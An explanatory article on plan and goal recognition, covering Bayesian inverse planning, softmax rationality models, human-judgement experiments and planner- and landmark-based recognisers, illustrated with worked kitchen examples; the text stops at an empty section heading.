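# Inferring People's Goals and Motives from Their Behaviour

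## What is being inferred, and from what

A person who plans looks for steps that will achieve a goal. Inferring goals from behaviour reverses this process, because the observer, meaning any person or system that draws conclusions from watching someone, sees the steps and looks for the goal they serve. Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the late 1970s, at first calling it plan recognition, and economists, control engineers and psychologists have developed their own versions of it.

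Inferring goals matters to researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, because a system must learn what people want and they leave much of it unstated. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an earlier complaint that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, gives no guidance on which reward would teach a robot to scramble an egg.

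### From action to motive

Suppose a woman walks into a kitchen, fills the kettle, switches it on and takes a mug from the cupboard. An observer could infer her action (filling a kettle), her plan (which continues with a teabag, hot water and milk), her goal (to have made tea) or a lasting preference (for tea over coffee at this hour). The observer could also infer a motive. She might be making tea because her sister has just come in from the rain, or because she is putting off her tax return. A video of the kitchen could look the same in either case.

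The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If we ask why a woman is filling a kettle, the answer might be that she wants to boil water, and if we ask why she wants to boil water, the answer might be that she wants to make tea. Thompson (1998), in the encyclopedia entry *Intention*, points out that these answers reverse the order of her reasoning, which went from end to means. An observer works back from means to end, and each step requires information that a video of her actions does not contain.

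In the tutorial *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) define activity recognition, the lowest level, as labelling each stretch of a noisy sensor stream, where the difficulty is mostly perception. Goal recognition, on their definitions, starts from clean symbols such as "took a mug", and is difficult because one symbol can support several conflicting hypotheses. Plan recognition has the richest output, a structure containing the steps already taken, the steps still to come and, traditionally, the goal. In their running example, Alice is making breakfast. Coffee goes in a mug and juice in a glass, so once she takes a mug, an observer can infer that she will drink coffee, but not whether she will eat a bagel or cereal. They also advise against the phrase "intent recognition", because people use it to mean too many different things.

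Even inferring a plan from actions requires assumptions as well as observations. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, showed this with a toy library of four plans. Hunting consists of getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank consists of getting a gun and going to the bank. Hiking requires only going to the woods, and cashing a cheque requires only going to the bank. Suppose an observer learns that a man has got a gun. This alone doesn't reveal his plan, because "hunters get guns" does not imply that whoever gets a gun is a hunter. To conclude that he is either hunting or robbing a bank, the observer must assume that the library is complete, so that every such action belongs to some plan in it. If the man then goes to the bank, he could still be planning to hunt and cashing a cheque first. The observer can conclude that he is robbing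 the bank only by also assuming that all the actions seen so far belong to one plan.

The next step is to infer the goal from the plan. This looks trivial when researchers use a library that lists each plan with its goal. Outside such a library, a plan has many effects, and the person wants only some of them. Boiling a kettle heats the water, but it also steams up the window. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* gives Donald Davidson's example of someone who flips a switch, turns on the light and so alerts a burglar. All three descriptions fit the same movement, but the person did only the first two things intentionally. For Anscombe, the question "Why?" does not apply when the person can answer "I did not know I was doing that."

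The inference also depends on how rational the observer assumes the person to be. Stronger assumptions rule out more goals, but the person's behaviour is likely to contradict them sooner. In an example from Lang's (2004) *A preference-based interpretation of other agents' actions*, a walker on a map of nine places sets out from A and goes to D. A strict observer, who assumes that people take shortest routes, can narrow the destination to three places. A lenient observer, who assumes only that people avoid useless steps, has to keep six. The walker then turns from D to C. The strict observer now has no candidates left, because no shortest route from A goes through D and then C. The lenient observer can still keep one, provided the walker may rethink on the way.

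Inferring a lasting preference requires still more knowledge and assumptions. Watching someone make one cup of tea shows little about what she usually likes if the coffee ran out yesterday. The observer has to know which options she had and which she knew about, and assume that today is typical and that she did not pick up the wrong tin.

Motives are the hardest to infer because two different motives can produce exactly the same movements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and a cream soda, and believes Gus can provide both. Either desire would make the trip reasonable, but in the example he goes for the haircut, not the soda. Davidson held that the real reason is the one that caused the act. Some of his opponents instead consider what the person would have done in other circumstances. For example, Mary eats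 asparagus for her health if she would have eaten it even without enjoying the taste, but wouldn't have eaten it if it had no health benefit. On either view, a single trip to the barber is too little evidence to identify Larry's motive. It would help to see whether he still goes when Gus has no soda.

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) ran into the difficulty of inferring motives from behaviour when they studied real people. Their system, Tempo, took screenshots of 14 people's computer use for a week and grouped the activity into increasingly broad levels, from clicks to long-term pursuits. They illustrate the difficulty with someone who updates a budget spreadsheet and texts a partner about schools in another city. The person evidently plans to move, but the motive could be to make a stable home for a growing family or to escape a community where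 they no longer belong.

In the trial, participants judged about 80% of Tempo's statements accurate, whether or not they had first described their circumstances to the system. When they had, the share of statements they thought reflected their own priorities rose from 73% to 87%. This improvement came from asking people, and observing them for longer might not have achieved the same. The description could also mislead the system. One participant protested, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer". The trial was small, and a week is a short time for judging a life goal.

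### Decision processes, Bayes' rule and games

Many of the methods describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (kettle cold, kettle boiled, tea made), the actions open to her in each state, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for the state that comes next, and a reward $r(s,a)$, a number for how much she values taking that action in that state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however she got there. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state; "when the kettle has boiled, pour nine times in ten" is a fragment of one. In the standard model, which Rawat and Rust set out, the person chooses the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The value $V$ of being in a state then satisfies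 Bellman's equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Suppose tea is worth 10 to her and arrives one step from now. The effort of boiling the kettle subtracts 1, and the kettle works 95 times in 100. If it fails, she gets nothing. A glass of juice is worth 6 and is available at once. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, making tea is worth $-1+0.9\times0.95\times10=7.55$, so she makes tea. With $\gamma=0.7$, it is worth 5.65, so she pours juice. An observer who sees her pour juice cannot tell whether she prefers juice or prefers tea but is too impatient to wait for it.

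An ideal decision-maker of this kind nearly always has one best action in each state, but real people act differently even when they seem to be in the same state. Econometricians attribute this variation to factors that the person knows about but the observer doesn't, such as a bad night's sleep. Under one standard assumption about these factors, the probabilities of the person's choices follow the softmax rule, in which better actions are more likely but not certain.

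Bayes' rule turns such probabilities around. The observer starts with a prior, $P(g)$, for each candidate goal, multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour $o$ if that were the goal, and rescales so that the results add up to 1:

$$P(g|o)=\frac{P(o|g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(o|g')\,P(g')}$$

Suppose the priors in this household are 0.3 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0.2 for juice. She fills the kettle with probability 0.9 if she wants tea, 0.5 if she wants coffee (there is also a coffee machine) and 0.01 if she wants juice. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.002, so the posterior is 52% for tea, 48% for coffee and under 1% for juice. Filling the kettle makes juice very unlikely and leaves tea and coffee almost equally likely. In a house of coffee drinkers, with priors of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the same act would give coffee a posterior of 79%.

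When a behaviour is equally probable under two goals, which goal is more likely depends only on the priors. *Contextual Priors Shape Action Understanding* (2024) gives the example of a hand reaching for the handle of a half-open door, which may move in the same way whether the person means to open the door or close it. In other cases, the movement is more informative. For example, the height of the wrist and the opening of the grip can help distinguish grasping a bottle to pour from grasping it to drink.

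People rely more on prior expectations when they judge higher-level intentions. *What Are They Up To?* (Chambon, Domenech and colleagues, 2011) describes four experiments in which viewers watched film clips of hands moving objects, cut short to vary the visual evidence. Viewers had to name a simple movement, the shape that a series of movements was building, or whether a player meant to cooperate. The experimenters made one answer more common than the rest; in the first experiment it came up 55% of the time, against 22% for each alternative. The resulting expectations swayed judgements about overall goals and cooperation more than judgements about simple movements. Relying more on expectations is sensible when the evidence is weaker, but it also means that wrong expectations distort judgements about higher-level intentions the most.

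A decision process has one decision-maker. When the outcome depends on what several people do, the right model is a game, which consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Suppose the woman and her sister have finished their tea. Each values a clean kitchen at 3. Washing up alone lowers the washer's payoff by 2, and sharing the job lowers each sister's payoff by 1. The woman's payoff comes first in each cell.

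| | Sister washes up | Sister leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| **She washes up** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **She leaves it** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. If one sister washes up and the other sits down, that is an equilibrium, because the first would fall from 1 to 0 by stopping and the second would fall from 3 to 2 by helping. Swapping their roles gives another equilibrium. The sisters would get the same payoffs in the same role, yet an observer who treated each as a lone decision-maker might conclude that only one of them cares about a clean kitchen.

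### Whether the person minds being watched

So far the woman has paid the observer no attention. Researchers call this keyhole recognition. *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021), a survey of 20 common assumptions in goal recognition, found that it is the default unless a paper states otherwise. Lang, for example, suggests assuming that the actor does not know the observer exists, to keep strategy out of the analysis.

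She may instead want the observer to understand her, which is called intended recognition. For example, she holds up a second mug and looks at her sister. The gesture does nothing to make tea; she makes it only to show what she has in mind. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) deals with plans that are easy to read in this way. It models the observer as a goal recogniser that compares, for each goal, the cost of the best plan containing the observed actions with the cost of the best plan overall.

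Or she may want to mislead, for example by filling the kettle noisily to cover the sound of the biscuit tin. Mirsky and colleagues call this adversarial, and other researchers call it deceptive.

The relation between the person and the observer changes what an action is evidence for. An observer who assumes the person doesn't care about being watched will infer from the noisy kettle that she wants tea, while one who suspects a trick may infer that she wants biscuits. Masters and Vered add that deceptive behaviour can be rational by the person's own costs but look irrational to an observer who applies different ones. When she chooses her actions with the observer's conclusions in mind, and the observer allows for that, their interaction is a game in the game-theoretic sense.

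### Where the methods come from

Plan recognition began as a tool of psychology. The review *Team Plan Recognition* reports that in 1978 psychologists and AI researchers used AI methods to test theories of how people understand other people's actions. Much of the early work used logic to reason about plans that researchers had written by hand, often about cooking.

The inverse problem was older in other fields. Structural econometrics, which estimates the preferences behind observed choices, goes back to the Cowles Foundation in the 1940s. Daniel McFadden gave it a model of single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended that model to sequences of choices in 1987. In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of inverse optimal control in 1964, asking which cost function a given controller minimises. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates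 a reward function from behaviour, in 2000. Later that decade, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand one another by inverse planning, in which the observer asks which goal would have led a rational planner to act this way. Masters and Vered count that work as one of three independent origins of goal recognition that compares behaviour with plans generated on demand instead of plans stored in a library. Rawat and Rust show that the equations used in economics and machine learning have since become nearly the same, though economists mainly want to predict how people would respond to a new tax or rule, and machine-learning researchers want to train agents from demonstrations.

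## Calculating how likely each goal is from a person's actions

The kettle calculation in the previous section assumed that someone who wants tea fills the kettle nine times in ten. Observers seldom have counts like that. In inverse planning, the observer instead works out how much effort each action would take a person with each goal, and assumes that people mostly avoid needless effort. Because this method doesn't need counts, it works even in a kitchen the observer has never seen.

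### The kitchen calculation

A woman stands in the kitchen doorway and can turn left or right. The observer lists three goals she might have and gives them priors of 0.3 for tea, 0.4 for a sandwich and 0.3 for cereal. For each goal, the observer plans the shortest route that starts with each turn and counts how many steps longer it is than the shortest route overall. If she wants tea, the shortest route starts with a left turn, and turning right adds 4 steps. If she wants a sandwich or cereal, the shortest route starts with a right turn, and turning left adds 4 steps for the sandwich or 2 for the cereal.

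The softmax rule, also known as the Boltzmann rule, turns these costs into probabilities:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-\beta C_g(s,a')}}$$

Here $C_g(s,a)$ is the lowest cost of any plan for goal $g$ that starts in state $s$ with action $a$, and the sum runs over all the actions available to her. Only differences in cost matter, because adding the same amount to the cost of every action cancels out, so the observer can count extra steps instead of whole journeys.

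The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly she avoids extra steps. At β = 1, each extra step makes an action about 2.7 times less likely relative to the alternative, compared with about 1.3 times at β = 0.25. At β = 0 she turns at random, and as β grows she comes closer to never making a mistake.

She turns left. The observer applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each prior by the probability of a left turn and rescaling (normalising) the results.

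| Goal | Prior | P(left), β = 1 | Prior × P(left) | Posterior, β = 1 | P(left), β = 0.25 | Posterior, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.3 | 0.982 | 0.295 | 0.87 | 0.731 | 0.50 |
| Sandwich | 0.4 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.269 | 0.24 |
| Cereal | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.036 | 0.11 | 0.378 | 0.26 |

Suppose two observers start from the same priors and see her make the same turn in the same kitchen. The one who assumes that she rarely wastes steps is 87% sure that she wants tea, while the one who assumes that she often does is only 50% sure. An observer's confidence therefore depends on the assumed β as well as on her behaviour, and one turn isn't enough to tell which β is right.

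More observations make up for a low β. The probabilities of successive actions multiply, so at β = 0.25 the posterior for tea would be 83% after three equally informative choices and 91% after four. Multiplying them assumes that her mistakes are independent. If she always goes round the kitchen clockwise out of habit, she will make the same "mistake" every time, and the observer will become far too confident.

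One way to choose β is to fit it to people whose goals are already known. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that shares control of a cursor with its user. The system measures cost by how far the user's input points away from the best direction for each goal, and its developers calibrated the goal inference on 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. This works for cursors because researchers can easily tell people where to move one, but labelled examples of what people want in their own kitchens are much harder to collect.

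People seem to allow for mistakes too. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) designed a treasure hunt in which players could spend points to watch a better-informed player before moving themselves. Players often watched for a step or two longer than the researchers' model did. The researchers suggest that players wanted to be sure the other player's last step wasn't a mistake.

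### Comparing the calculation with human judgement

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether people infer goals in roughly this way by comparing the model's numbers with people's ratings. They had already proposed the idea in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), with a qualitative account of human reasoning.

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched clips of a dot crossing a grid of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three goals, marked A, B and C. The experimenters described the dot as an intelligent alien. A wall stood in the way, and in some versions it had a gap. Each of the 99 clips stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In the models, a straight step carried a penalty of 1 and a diagonal step a penalty of about 1.4.

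The gap tested whether people consider routes the alien could have taken but didn't. With a solid wall, going round it was essentially the shortest route to both A and B, and participants rated the two goals about equally likely. When there was a gap on the way to B, going round the wall was evidence against B, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely if the alien had ignored the gap, even when its latest steps fitted A and B equally well.

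Baker and colleagues compared four models. One assumed that the alien had a single fixed goal. Another allowed it to change its goal, and a third allowed it to stop somewhere on the way. The simplest was a rule of thumb that ignored earlier movements and picked whatever the alien had last moved towards. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw longer paths and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants saw up to four paths by the same alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with participants' average answers, where 1 is a perfect fit.

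| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The correlation of 0.97 for inverse planning was only slightly higher than the 0.96 for the rule of thumb. In most clips the alien was simply heading for its goal, so every model gave much the same answer. Inverse planning's advantage came from a few clips, mainly those with a gap, in which the alien's earlier path was informative but its latest steps were not.

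The third experiment separates the models more clearly. An alien that makes a small detour once may have wandered, but if it passes through the same out-of-the-way square from several starting points, it probably wants to go there. Participants predicted that it would pass through that square again. Neither the rule of thumb nor a model that treats every detour as a change of mind can represent an alien's wish to visit a particular square along the way.

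No single model matched participants best in all three experiments, so people seem to consider different kinds of goal in different settings. Baker and colleagues found that this was reasonable, because in each experiment the model that best matched participants was also the one under which the aliens' movements were most probable.

These correlations measure how well the calculation predicts what observers think, not how often observers are right about real people. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, told participants which goals were possible (except in the third experiment) and gave the models the alien's costs.

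### Getting the costs right

Real actions involve a body, unlike the movements of a dot on a grid, so the number of steps is often a poor measure of their effort. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) modelled a person rearranging blocks with two hands and slightly inaccurate movements, under simulated gravity. The model measures a plan's effort by the kinetic energy of the movements, and applies the Boltzmann rule to whole plans instead of single actions. Sixty participants saw someone's first move and chose which of two finished structures the person was aiming for, or saw the finished structure and chose which of two first moves had led to it. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' judgements at 0.88.

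A version without gravity fitted significantly worse. In one example, picking up a red block makes the blocks resting on it fall into their final places. An observer who ignores gravity would think this move leaves most of the work to do, when it is the way to finish that takes the least effort. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.0, which learned from large collections of images and text, also matched participants less well.

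The rules of a situation affect how hard each goal is to reach as much as its physics does. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) described a game show in words. In one version, the gold and silver trophies are behind a yellow door, the bronze trophy is behind a red door, and each key opens a door of its own colour. Alice picks up a red key, so she is probably after bronze. In another version, gold and silver are behind a green door, bronze is still behind a red door, and keys open only doors of a different colour. Here the red key can open the green door but not the red one, which suggests that Alice is after gold or silver.

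Their system uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to translate such descriptions into code, and then runs inverse planning on that code. It predicted the judgements of 46 participants better than 2023 language models did when prompted directly. GPT-4 on its own did moderately well, mainly on the simpler versions. The separate translation step also makes errors easier to find, because a person can read the code and check whether the keys open the right doors.

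### Pauses and goals that are out of reach

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a security guard watching someone approach a locked door on camera. If the person walks past the door, they are probably going to the lounge beyond it. If they stop outside for a long time, they may have wanted to enter the locked room. The guard is using the pause as evidence of a goal that the person cannot achieve.

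A pause fits into Bayes' rule like any other observation. If $a$ stands for the actions and $t$ for the thinking time before each one, and the observer treats the two as independent once the goal is fixed, then:

$$P(g\mid a,t)\propto P(g)\,P(a\mid g)\,P(t\mid g)$$

To find out how much people use this information, Zhang and colleagues recruited 100 participants for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. Participants first solved puzzles themselves, some of them impossible, and then judged which of two targets another player was aiming for. Pauses can help reveal a player's target, because when participants played maps with one easy and one hard target, they thought for an average of 2.8 seconds when aiming for the easy one and 7.8 seconds when aiming for the hard one.

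As observers, participants relied mostly on the player's actions. When only one target was reachable, their average confidence that it was the player's goal was 0.56 before the player moved. It rose to 0.81 when the player moved towards that target and fell to 0.24 when the player moved towards the unreachable one. Participants were quite willing to believe that a player was pursuing an unreachable target, which many planning programs cannot infer because they discard unreachable goals at the start.

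Pauses had less effect. On the maps with an easy target, confidence in it rose from 0.69 to 0.86 after a quick move, but only to 0.75 after a slow one. On maps where one target had two competing routes, a long pause made almost no difference (0.56 against 0.58). That may be sensible, since participants' own thinking times on those maps had differed by less than a second. Adding timing to the best model improved its fit on the maps with an easy target, but not overall.

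The kind of planner made a much larger difference. A model that assumed the player searched for a route while moving fitted participants' judgements far better than one that assumed the player followed a perfect route from the start.

### Inferring a goal from one picture

Sometimes the observer sees no actions at all, only where a person is at one moment. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, extended inverse planning to this case. The observer has to consider where the person may have come from as well as where they may be going. For each goal, the probability of a picture that shows the person in state $x$ is a sum over all the paths that pass through $x$:

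$$P(x\mid g)=\sum_{\pi\,\ni\,x}\frac{P(\pi\mid g)}{|\pi|}$$

$P(\pi\mid g)$ is the probability that someone with goal $g$ takes path $\pi$, including the probability of starting where the path starts. The observer divides this probability by the path's length, $|\pi|$, because the camera could have caught the person at any point along the path.

Suppose a photograph shows the woman beside the fridge. Someone making a sandwich walks 10 steps and passes the fridge 90% of the time, so the probability of photographing her there is 0.9/10, or 0.09. For cereal, with 8 steps and an 80% chance of passing the fridge, it is 0.1. For tea, with 6 steps and a 30% chance, it is 0.05. With the same priors as before, the posterior is 44% for a sandwich, 37% for cereal and 19% for tea.

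The calculation is difficult because there are so many possible paths. An earlier method simulated complete journeys and threw away those that missed the observed position. Even on a grid of 7 by 7 squares, it needed more than 300,000 simulated journeys per goal. Chandra and colleagues start from the observed position and work forwards to the goal and backwards to possible starting points, so every simulated path includes that position. They took the idea from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most light leaving a lamp never reaches the camera.

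With 10 samples per goal, the results on simple grids were close to those with 1,000. A harder task was to work out what word someone had been spelling with blocks before a fire alarm interrupted them. There, 10 samples still gave a large error, averaging 0.36 on a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (complete disagreement). The older method had an average error of 0.99.

The model's answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 participants across the tasks. For example, both inferred that someone standing beside a green key wanted the gem behind the green door. The method has to consider every candidate goal in turn, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of goals.

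### Where the priors come from

Most studies of this kind give every goal the same prior. This is convenient, but it makes the inferred probabilities depend on how the observer divides up the goals. If the list has one entry for tea and three for different sandwiches, equal priors make a sandwich three times as likely as tea before the observer has seen the person do anything.

Records of what a person did before can help estimate how likely each goal is before they act. Without such records, the difficulty of each goal may help. The softmax rule compares actions only within a goal, so it doesn't in itself make a distant or difficult goal less likely. Zhang and colleagues found that people take difficulty into account. Before any move, 61% of responses favoured the reachable target over the unreachable one. On maps where one target was easy, participants preferred it whether or not the other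 was reachable, which suggests that they treat an impossible goal as a very difficult one.

Their model gives each target a difficulty score, $s$, equal to 5 plus the number of moves in the shortest solution, with the same score for unreachable targets as for the hardest reachable one. The prior for target A is then:

$$P(A)=\frac{s_B}{s_A+s_B}$$

If A takes 5 moves and B takes 15, the scores are 10 and 20, so A gets a prior of two thirds. These priors correlated with participants' expectations at 0.91. Once the player had moved, though, the choice of prior had only a small effect on how well the models fitted. The prior enters the calculation once, and each informative action then multiplies the odds again.

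Priors based on statistics from other settings can also mislead. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked people to guess which word someone was spelling with lettered blocks. A prior based on how often words appear in ordinary text matched their guesses poorly. The best match came from flattening the frequencies, roughly by taking the fourth root, so that a word 10,000 times as common in print was only ten times as likely to be the goal. Evidently, people don't choose words for a game the way writers do, or at least observers don't expect them to.

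### When the true goal is not on the list

If a goal is missing from the list of candidates, its prior probability is zero, and no amount of evidence can raise it. The standard definition of goal recognition rules this problem out by assumption. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that the definition requires one of the candidate goals to explain the observations.

The calculation gives an answer even when none of the goals considered explains the action well. Suppose the woman turns round in the doorway and leaves. The probability of this is 0.002 if she wants tea and 0.0005 if she wants a sandwich or cereal. After normalisation, the posterior for tea is 63%, although leaving would be a very odd way to make it. An observer can detect the poor fit from the total before normalisation, which is about 0.001, but not from the final percentages alone.

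One remedy is to add "something else" to the list, with a prior of, say, 0.1 and an equal probability for each of her three possible actions. If she turns left, "something else" stays at about 10%, and tea comes out at 79% instead of the 87% it had without the new entry. If she leaves, "something else" rises to 97%. The observer then knows that the list is inadequate but still doesn't know what she wants.

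A missing goal can also distort the estimate of β. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs back. She may have just posted a letter, but an observer who considers only final destinations can explain her path only as erratic. In their first experiment, the model with one fixed goal fitted best at β = 0.5, because it could account for detours only as mistakes. The models that allowed changes of mind or stops on the way fitted best at 2.0 and 2.5. A low estimate of someone's rationality may therefore mean that they make many mistakes, or that the observer has not considered their actual goal.

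Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how people come up with possible goals. In their experiment, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. After each move, their model proposes likely completions of the partly built words, rather than starting with a complete list. It then uses inverse planning to check each proposal against all the moves so far, and drops those that fit badly. For example, "ink" suggests "pink". If the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because they would have to take the T off again.

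The model's guesses were closest to the participants' when it kept only two samples at a time. The overlap was then 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.31 for a calculation over every possible word. Two groups of participants overlapped with each other by 0.44, so the model does not explain all of their reasoning. Proposing goals from early progress can also lead to errors. When the first few moves happened to suggest the wrong word, both the participants and the model tended to keep it for too long.

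## Recognising a goal when there are many goals and many ways to reach them

Researchers often test goal recognition in a simulated kitchen with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. As Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, this allows more than 1,000 meals, many of which begin with the same steps. A cook can also do many steps in more than one order, so nobody could write out every plan for an observer to check.

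Early recognisers nevertheless relied on plan libraries, which are collections of plans like those for hunting and bank robbery in Kautz's example. A library can save space by splitting plans into parts, so that several meals share one entry for chopping an onion. But somebody still has to write an entry for each way of doing each thing. If the library only includes heating water in a kettle, the recogniser cannot explain why someone is heating it in a pan. Library entries also tend to leave out what each action requires and what it changes, so a program cannot work out the missing plan.

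### Using a planner instead of a library

In 2009, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Given a description of what must be true before each action and what the action changes, a planner constructs plans on demand, including plans for making tea and toast at the same time, which are awkward for a library that lists the two separately. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to translate a library into a description that a planner can use, so old libraries don't have to be thrown away.

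In their first version, a goal stayed on the list only if one of the cheapest plans for it contained the observed actions, so a single wasted step could eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced this test with a comparison of two costs. For each goal $G$, the planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions $O$, with cost $c(G,O)$, and the cheapest plan that does not, with cost $c(G,\bar O)$. The likelihood of the observations is then:

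$$P(O\mid G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\,[c(G,O)-c(G,\bar O)]}}$$

This is the softmax rule applied to a choice between plans that contain the observed actions and plans that don't. Suppose the woman in the kitchen fills the kettle, β is 1 and the three goals below have equal priors. If she wants tea, she could heat the water in a pan instead, but that would take more effort. If she wants coffee, the kettle and the coffee machine take equal effort. If she wants a sandwich, filling the kettle is wasted effort.

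| Goal | Cheapest plan with kettle | Cheapest plan without | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 10 | 13 | 0.95 | 64% |
| Coffee | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Sandwich | 11 | 8 | 0.05 | 3% |

The planner needs no changes. The recogniser adds one fact to the description of the kitchen, which becomes true only when all the observed actions have happened in order. The planner then finds the optimal plan that reaches the goal with this fact true, and the optimal plan that reaches it with the fact false. The plans may contain other actions between the observed ones, so the method still works when the observer misses some of what the person does.

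Comparing the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions with the cheapest plan that avoids them can distinguish goals that a comparison with the cheapest plan overall cannot. Suppose someone on a grid without diagonal moves takes one step up. One possible goal is straight ahead, and two others are ahead to the left and right. The step lies on a shortest route to all three, so it adds no cost for any of them. However, someone who wants the goal straight ahead would need two extra moves to avoid that step, while someone who wants either of the others could start sideways without extra moves. With β = 1, the likelihood of the step is 0.88 for the goal straight ahead and 0.5 for each of the others.

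The method can also handle indirect routes. In one example, someone starts at the bottom of an 11-by-11 grid and takes a roundabout path to one of six goals. The path doesn't match a shortest route to any goal, so the 2009 version would rule out all six. The 2010 version rates A, B and C as most likely at first, then C and D after seven steps, and E, the true goal, after eleven.

One weakness of the formula is that it includes only the best plan of each kind. If there are four equally good ways to make coffee and only one uses the kettle, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, whereas counting all four plans would give 0.25.

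The method is also slow because the planner has to run twice for every goal. In one set of problems, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a planner that always finds the lowest-cost plan, the true word was among the most likely answers every time, even when the recogniser was given only 10% of the actions, though it then returned six words on average. Each problem took between 20 and 35 minutes. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but its cost estimates were less accurate. The true word was never among the most likely answers when the recogniser was given 10% of the actions, and was among them 73% of the time when it was given all of them.

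### Landmarks

A faster method looks for landmarks, the steps that every plan for a goal must include. However the woman makes tea, she has to heat some water. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but programs can find many of them quickly, and they can do so before the person has done anything. After that, recognising the goal is mostly a matter of counting. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the person has already achieved:

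$$\text{score}(G)=\frac{\text{number of landmarks achieved for }G}{\text{total number of landmarks for }G}$$

Many goals share landmarks, which makes their scores hard to tell apart. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) describes a second score that gives rarer landmarks more weight. A landmark that belongs to one candidate goal has a weight of 1, one that belongs to two has a weight of 1/2, and so on. A goal's score is the total weight of its achieved landmarks divided by the total weight of all its landmarks.

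Suppose the woman takes out a mug and puts a teabag in it. All three goals below require a mug, so the mug landmark has a weight of 1/3. Tea and coffee both require hot water, so that landmark has a weight of 1/2. The remaining landmarks each have a weight of 1.

| Goal | Landmarks | Simple score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Mug out, water hot, teabag in mug | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Coffee | Mug out, water hot, coffee in mug | 0.33 | 0.18 |
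| Cocoa | Mug out, milk hot, cocoa in mug | 0.33 | 0.14 |

A goal with several parts can be scored in two ways. If someone wants tea and toast, and has achieved all three landmarks for tea but not the single one for toast, the simple score is 75%. The original version of the method averaged the scores for each part instead, which gives 50%. *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) notes that it is unclear which version recognises goals better.

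Landmark scores are not probabilities, and wasted steps don't lower them. They also favour goals with few landmarks. If "get a mug out" were on the list, it would have had a perfect score after the woman's first action, whatever she did next. Landmarks can still be used to discard low-scoring goals quickly, before a slower method is run on the rest.

### Hierarchical and learned recognisers

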